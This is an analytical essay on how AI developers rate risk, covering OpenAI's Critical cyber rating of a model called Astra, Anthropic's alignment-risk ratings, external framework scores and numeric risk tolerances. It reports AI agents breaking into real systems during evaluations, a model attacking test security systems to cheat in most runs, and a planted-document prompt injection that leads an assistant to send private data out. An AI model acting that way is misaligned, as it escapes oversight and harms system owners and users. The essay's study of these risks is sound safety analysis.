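"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, although it sounds like a statement of low probability. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that failing some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. For example, a model that can't exploit a simple, known flaw surely can't break into hardened systems, but a model that can exploit the flaw might or might not be able to.

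Suppose every model with Critical capabilities would pass a certain test, and 30 per cent of the less capable models being considered would pass it as well. The probability that a model is Critical after a pass depends on how likely it seemed beforehand:

| Probability before the test | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 77% |

OpenAI could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" in all three cases. The phrase works like Sherman Kent's "possible", which came without odds.

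The statement is also only about what Astra can do. For a severe cyberattack to happen, someone would have to get past the safeguards and use the capability, or the model would have to attack without permission. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that Astra had the capability, and a 1 in 100 chance of a severe attack within a year if it did. The chance of such an attack would then be 0.3 per cent. A reader who took "cannot rule out" as a rating of the danger to the public would be confusing the 30 per cent with the 0.3 per cent.

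#### A rule about who has to prove what

OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a model is safe enough for the lower level. Under Taggart and Wilke's rule for flood warnings, if missing a Critical model were 49 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, OpenAI should take the precautions whenever the probability that a model is Critical is above 2 per cent.

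OpenAI hasn't stated such a ratio, so nobody outside the company can tell how much doubt triggers the rule. The rule may also become less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the available tests, OpenAI won't be able to rule out Critical capabilities in any of them and will need harder tests to tell them apart.

In August, OpenAI responded by isolating its testing environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls but let other work continue. The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, so whether this response complied depends on when the company considered them specified.

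### The decision of 1 September

OpenAI's wording about Astra became firmer. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI now believed Astra met it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

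Experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system. It combined unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, which is much stronger than a failure to rule it out. OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because the threshold requires a model to attack "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Someone reading "many" strictly could have waited for more examples, but OpenAI based its decision on the evidence as a whole.

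#### A higher grade with more safeguards

On the same day, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The two statements are compatible because the Critical level describes what the model can do, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. In the earlier example, proof of the capability would raise the first probability from 30 to 100 per cent. If better safeguards cut the second probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of a severe attack would still fall from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent.

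OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Other safeguards might stop some of the rest, but persistent attackers can also try many times.

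In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then ran another test, in which it gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. A count of zero is more reassuring when there are more tests. If there were 100, a true rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be consistent with the result.

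These figures could help estimate a probability, but OpenAI didn't combine them into an estimate when it announced the decision. In August, it had said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

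### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall ratings concern alignment risk, the risk that a model will act on goals its developer didn't intend. The ratings changed little for most of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| June | Alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
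| 30 June | Alignment risk from Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures, in the report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

#### How Anthropic argued for "very low"

Anthropic based its February rating on an argument about one model, Opus 4.6, and how people used it. The company said its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. It did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Monitoring, security controls and checks for hidden goals were already in place.

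Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also assesses sabotage as a threat. Its case draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers have found it to produce a subtly misaligned model on purpose. These are sensible reasons to think sabotage is improbable, but none is a failure rate, so an assessor has to judge how much they reduce the probability.

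In July, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 by comparing the model with Fable 5, which already had a "very low" rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 (the report a developer publishes with a new model) says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying tendencies. This comparison saves work, but if the rating for Fable 5 was too low, the same argument makes the rating for Opus 5 too low as well.

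#### Different risks under the same words

Anthropic's "very low" rating is an example of range compression, because it covered risks that Anthropic itself considered different in size. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave that rating while saying that the model posed a higher risk than its predecessors. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by thezvi, quotes a similar qualification for Opus 5. The comparison with earlier models is useful because it shows that the risk rose, but it doesn't show by how much.

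A correction in June shows another weakness of undefined words. Anthropic (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary didn't match a later section. A wrong number could get into a summary in the same way, but without definitions, readers who noticed the mismatch couldn't tell which word fitted the evidence or how much the difference mattered.

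The ratings also cover somewhat different things. The February rating was for sabotage, which is one way a model could cause harm. The July rating was for one model's alignment risk, and the September rating was for catastrophic harm from alignment risks. Anthropic treats the September rating as a change on the same scale when it writes "low rather than very low". To compare the ratings exactly, a reader would have to know whether they covered the same harms, uses and period.

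#### Why the rating rose

Anthropic attributes the September change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Free Press Journal reports that the company had found evidence that its own models broke into real systems during tests. The announcement gave no probability or time period for "low" or "very low", and readers may attach quite different numbers to these words.

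Uncertainty alone can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose Anthropic had been sure that the yearly probability of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000. After the incidents, it thinks that figure is 90 per cent likely to be right, with a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is now 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900. It has risen about elevenfold, although Anthropic's most likely figure hasn't changed.

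An intelligence analyst would report likelihood and confidence separately. If Anthropic did the same, readers could tell whether it now thought its models were more dangerous or was less sure of its earlier reasoning. The difference affects what to do next, because better investigation might bring the rating back down only in the second case. The incidents are also relevant to older ratings, because they involved models that Anthropic had already built.

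### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept, in words or numbers. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. These are the overall scores and those for analysis and evaluation:

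| Company | Overall | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Anthropic ranked first overall because of its governance and its plans for treating risks. OpenAI and Meta led on analysis and evaluation, which covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

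The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median of 18, but only 39 per cent for analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying each other, but to set better limits on risk they would need methods that none of them has yet published.

#### Limits of the scores

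The scores measure what a company promises in its framework, so a careful company with a short document scores badly, while one that breaks detailed promises can score well. A company also gains credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. Some of the scored versions are now old. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though the researchers disclose this.

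The arithmetic has the same problem as multiplying ranks in a matrix. Assessors choose a description such as "partially addressed", which counts as 25 per cent, or "well addressed", which counts as 75. Suppose company A partially addresses two equally important criteria, and company B addresses one well and ignores the other. A scores 25 per cent and B scores 37.5. If "partially addressed" counted as 40 per cent, the descriptions would still be in the same order, but A would score higher than B. A gap of one point between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means very little, while the gap between either of them and Cohere probably reflects a real difference.

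Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release.

The Future of Life Institute compares eight companies in words and judges them against the EU code's call for clear and measurable thresholds. It describes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as mainly qualitative. It found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The comparison uses frameworks from 2025, so it doesn't cover the second version of Meta's framework or OpenAI's governance framework. Readers can see why two companies differ more easily from its descriptions than from a single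 score, but they have to decide how much each difference matters.

### Why developers give levels instead of probabilities

One reason is that the science of these probabilities is immature. Cohere says that studies of how likely some capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". On those grounds, its framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously. When OpenAI had only weak evidence about Astra, it did the opposite and took precautions because it couldn't rule out the danger. Not knowing a probability is a good reason not to publish a precise figure, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

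Developers also lack past disasters from which to estimate likelihood. OpenAI says some harms may need significant safeguards even though they have never happened. Capability levels let a company prepare for such harms using tests it can run today. For example, a company can test whether a model finds unknown flaws in a browser, while any estimate of the likelihood of a major cyberattack would also depend on what criminals, governments and defenders do.

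Choosing the limit is also hard. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept a list of worrying capabilities and shared it only with selected organisations. Meta also withholds details of how its disaster scenarios could unfold. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold a recipe for an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a probability, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a scenario has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year.

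Levels also leave a company room for judgement. OpenAI bases its decisions on all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and a fixed numeric rule might force it to ignore a problem that its tests had missed. Stelling and colleagues object that a company always accepts some risk when it chooses its safeguards, whether or not it states how much. If it doesn't, outsiders can't easily tell when it starts accepting more.

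## Can a qualitative scale do the work of a numeric tolerance for AI?

A qualitative scale can partly replace a numeric tolerance. A regulator can use one to set a limit and roughly compare developers, but only if its categories have published numeric boundaries. Even then, the regulator can't use it to add risks together. But numeric estimates of AI risk are also weak. Even for cyberattacks, one of the best-studied areas, two panels' estimates of the same risk have differed by more than a factor of ten. Several researchers therefore combine the two approaches, for example by describing a harm in words and limiting its probability with a number.

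### Five jobs for a limit

Suppose a regulator wants to limit the chance that criminals use AI to black out a city. It could require such a blackout to be "very unlikely", forbid any model whose risk falls in a red cell of a matrix, or set a limit of 1 per cent per year. The limit has five jobs to do:

| Job | Undefined word | Matrix with numeric bands | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a limit in advance | No | Yes, at the edge of a band | Yes |
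| Decide whether a system meets it | Only by judgement | If the estimate's whole range is on one side of the edge | If the estimate's whole range is on one side of the limit |
| Compare developers | No | If they differ by more than a band | If they use the same method |
| Add up risks | No | Only to within a wide range | If it is clear how the risks are connected |
| Check estimates afterwards | Hardly | For frequent events | For frequent events |

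#### Fixing the limit

A developer that promises to keep a blackout "very unlikely" can decide what the phrase means after seeing its test results. A matrix prevents this if its bands have numeric edges, but then it contains a numeric tolerance. If the red cells begin at a 1 per cent chance per year, the regulator has set a tolerance of 1 per cent per year. Either way, the regulator must also define the harm, including how many homes lose power and for how long.

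#### Placing a system on one side of it

Suppose a developer's experts put the yearly chance of a blackout at 0.3 per cent, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 3 per cent. The best estimate meets the 1 per cent limit, but the top of the range is three times the limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety buffers for such cases, with larger buffers where measurement is poorer or the risk is more severe. Because the top of the range here is ten times the best estimate, the regulator could require a best estimate below 0.1 per cent, but it couldn't calculate a buffer like this if the limit were "very unlikely".

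A capability threshold is easier to apply, because a developer can test for an ability directly. However, Murray, Quarks and colleagues object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that a developer that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are sufficient.

#### Comparing developers

If one developer reports a risk of 0.3 per cent and another reports 0.6 per cent, the twofold difference may come from who made the estimates. Murray and colleagues compared human experts with experts simulated by an AI model, and the humans expected a much larger increase in risk from the same technology, sometimes more than ten times as large. Until developers estimate risk by the same method, a common matrix with tenfold bands may be about as good for comparing them as exact figures.

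Caputo and colleagues want more standardized methods, partly so that governments can see which systems contribute most to the overall risk. They also suggest that public bodies, such as national AI security institutes, supply information about what attackers can do, because AI companies are poorly placed to collect it.

#### Checking the estimates afterwards

A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks is hard to disprove. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a forecast of a tenfold increase. If recorded damage then stays flat, the forecasters know to review their model. Checking the forecast this way is imperfect, since AI systems keep changing while the damage is being recorded.

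A regulator can't check an estimate for a rare harm by waiting for the harm to happen, because that would take too long. But a numeric model of a blackout caused by a cyberattack would break it into steps, and some of those steps happen often, such as an employee giving a password to a fake website. Security firms could check the model's estimates for the common steps within a year, which they couldn't do if the whole blackout had a single rating of "very unlikely".

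### Adding up ten small risks

Suppose a model poses ten independent risks, each with a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year. On the climate panel's scale, each disaster is "very unlikely", which means below 10 per cent. The chance that at least one occurs is:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

A 34 per cent chance is "about as likely as not" on the same scale. No rule for combining the words could produce this answer, because the same ten words also fit quite different totals:

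| Chance of each disaster | Word for each | Chance of at least one | Word for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Very unlikely | 9.6% | Very unlikely |
| 2% | Very unlikely | 18% | Unlikely |
| 4% | Very unlikely | 34% | About as likely as not |
| 9% | Very unlikely | 61% | About as likely as not |

A rule that combines ten ratings of "very unlikely" always gives the same result, so it must be wrong in some of these rows. The same is true of a rule that combines ten risks in one cell of a matrix. If the cell has numeric bounds, an assessor can calculate a range. For ten independent risks, each between 1 and 10 per cent, the chance that at least one occurs is between about 10 and 65 per cent. That range is correct but rarely precise enough to settle a decision.

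Numbers alone aren't enough either, because the formula assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose all ten disasters require criminals to steal the model, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If they do steal it, each disaster has a 40 per cent chance, so each still has a 4 per cent chance overall. But the chance of at least one disaster is only about 10 per cent, because none can happen without the theft. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues use the formula for independent routes to an attack, but separately calculate any step that the routes share.

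Expected losses are simpler to add. If each of the ten disasters would cost $1 billion, their total expected loss is $400 million per year, whether or not they are independent.

Regulators face the same problem across companies. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion is about one company at a time. If five developers each create an independent 1 per cent chance of a disaster per year, the combined chance is almost 5 per cent. A regulator that wanted a combined limit of 1 per cent could allow each developer about 0.2 per cent, much as European aviation guidance divides its limit among 100 possible failures. If the combined limit were only described as "low", the regulator couldn't calculate each developer's share.

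### A numeric probability for a harm described in words

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, would eventually like regulators to set a numeric limit on probability multiplied by severity. Because severity is often hard to measure, they accept for now describing the harm in words and limiting its probability with a number. Their example allows at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

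Because the limit is a number, its implications can be calculated. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be 65 per cent, which many people might consider far too high. The verbal half is less clear, since "damage" could mean a broken water pump or a month without electricity. It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent limit applies to each model separately. If it does, and 20 models each had an independent risk at the limit, the chance of an attack within a single year would be 88 per cent. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. This suggests one limit for all systems, but each company would then need to know its share.

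A company can't observe this probability directly, so it translates the tolerance into measures of the model's ability, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and of how well the safeguards work. Once it knows the tolerance and the model's ability, it can work out how good the safeguards must be.

Suppose experts judge that a model with a certain score would create a 40 per cent chance of an attack per year if anyone could use it freely. If the chance falls in proportion to the share of attackers that the safeguards stop, the safeguards must stop at least 75 per cent of attackers to meet the 10 per cent limit. A more capable model with an 80 per cent chance would need safeguards that stop at least 87.5 per cent. If the company can't achieve this, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development. A company whose limit was "unlikely" could not derive the 75 per cent figure.

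They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation. Until that happens, they want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

### Numbers first, then scenarios, then capabilities

*Risk Tiers*, a June 2025 memo by Caputo and colleagues, recommends three kinds of risk tier in order of preference. The memo grew out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

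They would use numeric tiers wherever possible. Cyberattacks are a good candidate, because a long record of attacks without AI provides a baseline and organisations already report incidents. Minor AI attacks will also probably come before major ones, which would give assessors early data.

One proposal for risks that can't be measured is to use tiers based on scenarios. The top tier describes a harm that has fully happened, and the lower tiers describe partial versions of it. For AI propaganda, the top tier might be a campaign that changes the result of a national election, and a lower one might be a network of fake accounts that persuades voters in a single town. Two assessors are more likely to agree about which of these has happened than about whether the risk is "moderate". However, the scenarios alone don't give the chance of moving from one tier to the next.

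Caputo and colleagues treat capability tiers as a last resort, for risks that don't fit a scenario. Most leading developers already use capability tiers as their main method.

The memo illustrates its numeric tiers with a matrix. A 1 per cent chance of serious harm and an 85 per cent chance of relatively insignificant harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 5 and 95 per cent might both be unacceptable. If one limit on expected loss applies to both harms, these figures imply that the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad has a specific reason to object. Nobody could work out this range if the matrix used "unlikely" and "likely" instead of percentages.

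The form of the limit also affects how a regulator can enforce it. If the limit is numeric, a regulator could give each company a risk budget and let it choose the cheapest safeguards that stay within it. It would be hard to tell from a verbal scale whether a company's cheaper safeguards were as good, so the regulator might do better to require the same safeguards for every model in a tier. Caputo and colleagues think fixed requirements may be preferable while the science of safeguards is young, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

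The memo isn't independent support for the other two mixed designs, because its 15 authors include their lead authors, Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, as well as Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos. It also doesn't report any test of whether assessors would put the same system in the same tier.

### Broad bands with recorded reasons

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. An assessor starts with a feature of an AI system, such as an ability or its access to files, and traces how it could lead to harm. For example, an AI assistant might read a document that someone has planted among the files it consults, follow the instructions hidden inside and send private data to a stranger.

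The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of the harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact probabilities because new or rare AI harms have little or no historical record. They also choose to cover many risks roughly rather than a few in depth, because they value "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one.

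According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, they estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying bands makes the result less precise. Suppose an assessor puts the first probability between 10 and 100 per cent, and the other two between 1 and 10 per cent. The product could then be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 per cent, a thousandfold range, although each input covers only a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the plausible range is closer to fiftyfold. Reporting the result as a single tenfold band would still overstate its precision.

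The assessor also records the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate. Suppose the record shows that the assessor put the likelihood of misuse below 10 per cent because outsiders couldn't get a copy of the model. If someone later steals a copy, anyone reading the record can find the estimates that need to change. The word "unlikely" alone in a matrix cell wouldn't show that the rating depended on security. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook that combines all the estimates into a report card.

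### Building a number from expert estimates

The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, from December 2025, sets out six steps for estimating an AI risk in numbers:

1. Choose representative scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents.
4. Choose tests that measure the relevant abilities of AI models.
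5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model with a given test score.
6. Combine the answers into an overall range.

For deliberate attacks, the second step produces four factors:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is $50 million per year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30 per cent, the expected damage rises to about $143 million. A committee that rated each change in words might call all four "slight" and miss that the damage had almost tripled.

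In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution, so a regulator can see the spread as well as the average.

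#### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They measured AI ability with two sets of 40 security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. To answer in full, each expert would have to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, which is weeks or months of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five different experts.

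The researchers compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies the factors, such gaps compound. If all three quantities were 70 per cent lower, the total would be lower by a factor of about 37.

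The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and the effects of more capable AI. One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. At least three-quarters of the human panel's results for total risk were below the average, because a few very large ones pulled it up. A regulator who compared the average with a limit would therefore depend heavily on the most extreme estimates, and the researchers admit that people find extreme events hard to estimate.

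With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The fall may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI systems and that defenders don't improve. The scenarios also had to be narrow enough to estimate, so they don't add up to the total risk from AI cyberattacks, and a regulator couldn't yet compare the results with an overall tolerance.

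In an early test of the method, the researchers gave one reviewer 12 baseline probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and a reviewer who catches planted errors may still miss a mistake that all experts share. One of their models also predicts that once AI systems can solve all the BountyBench tasks, attacks that both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it will increase substantially. Security firms could check this prediction.

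*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulated expert panels, describes numeric modelling of AI risk as still emerging and cyberattacks as among its most developed areas, so other risks will probably be harder to estimate.

### What the case for qualitative scales supports

The best argument for qualitative scales is that these estimates are too wide to fit one numeric category. If the plausible range for a disaster runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 per year, it covers three tenfold categories, and choosing one would be guesswork. Reporting the whole range is still better than choosing a word, since "unlikely" would hide both how wide the range is and how high its upper end is. If the range runs from negligible to intolerable, it is too wide to help, and describing a scenario and attaching safeguards to it is more useful. Caputo and colleagues recommend this approach when the error bars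 are unacceptably large.

Some harms are also hard to measure. Caputo and colleagues give damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as examples. If a government used AI to identify a journalist's confidential sources, any price put on the harm would be arbitrary. This is a strong reason to describe the severity in words, but the probability can still be a number. A regulator could set a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year on the chance that a model helps a government identify a journalist's confidential sources. Such a limit fits the mixed form that Campos and colleagues propose.

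A slow decline in public trust has no single moment at which the harm occurs, so a yearly probability would mean little. Murray and colleagues don't claim their method works for diffuse harms, such as disruption to the labour market. For harms like these, a regulator may do best with a written description of what to watch for, which would be far more informative than a rating of "moderate".

A single figure, such as "0.3 per cent" based on nine people's guesses, implies more knowledge than exists. Giving a range, with a note on who produced it and how, would prevent much of the misunderstanding. Where experts have no basis even for a range, describing a scenario is more honest than giving a number or calling the risk "unlikely".

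Companies may also choose the risk estimates that suit them. When two expert panels can differ tenfold, a developer close to its limit has a reason to hire the more optimistic one. A verbal limit makes a favorable result easier to get, because the developer can call its risk "low" without a different estimate. This objection is therefore a reason to have someone other than the developer choose the experts.

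Speed is the best reason to rate a risk with a word instead of a number. The human panel needed weeks or months for a single scenario, and a developer may release another model in that time. A safety team could screen possible misuses with words, as engineers do with a matrix, and estimate numbers only for those that look worst. To catch screening mistakes, the team could also estimate numbers for a few misuses picked at random from those it rated lowest.
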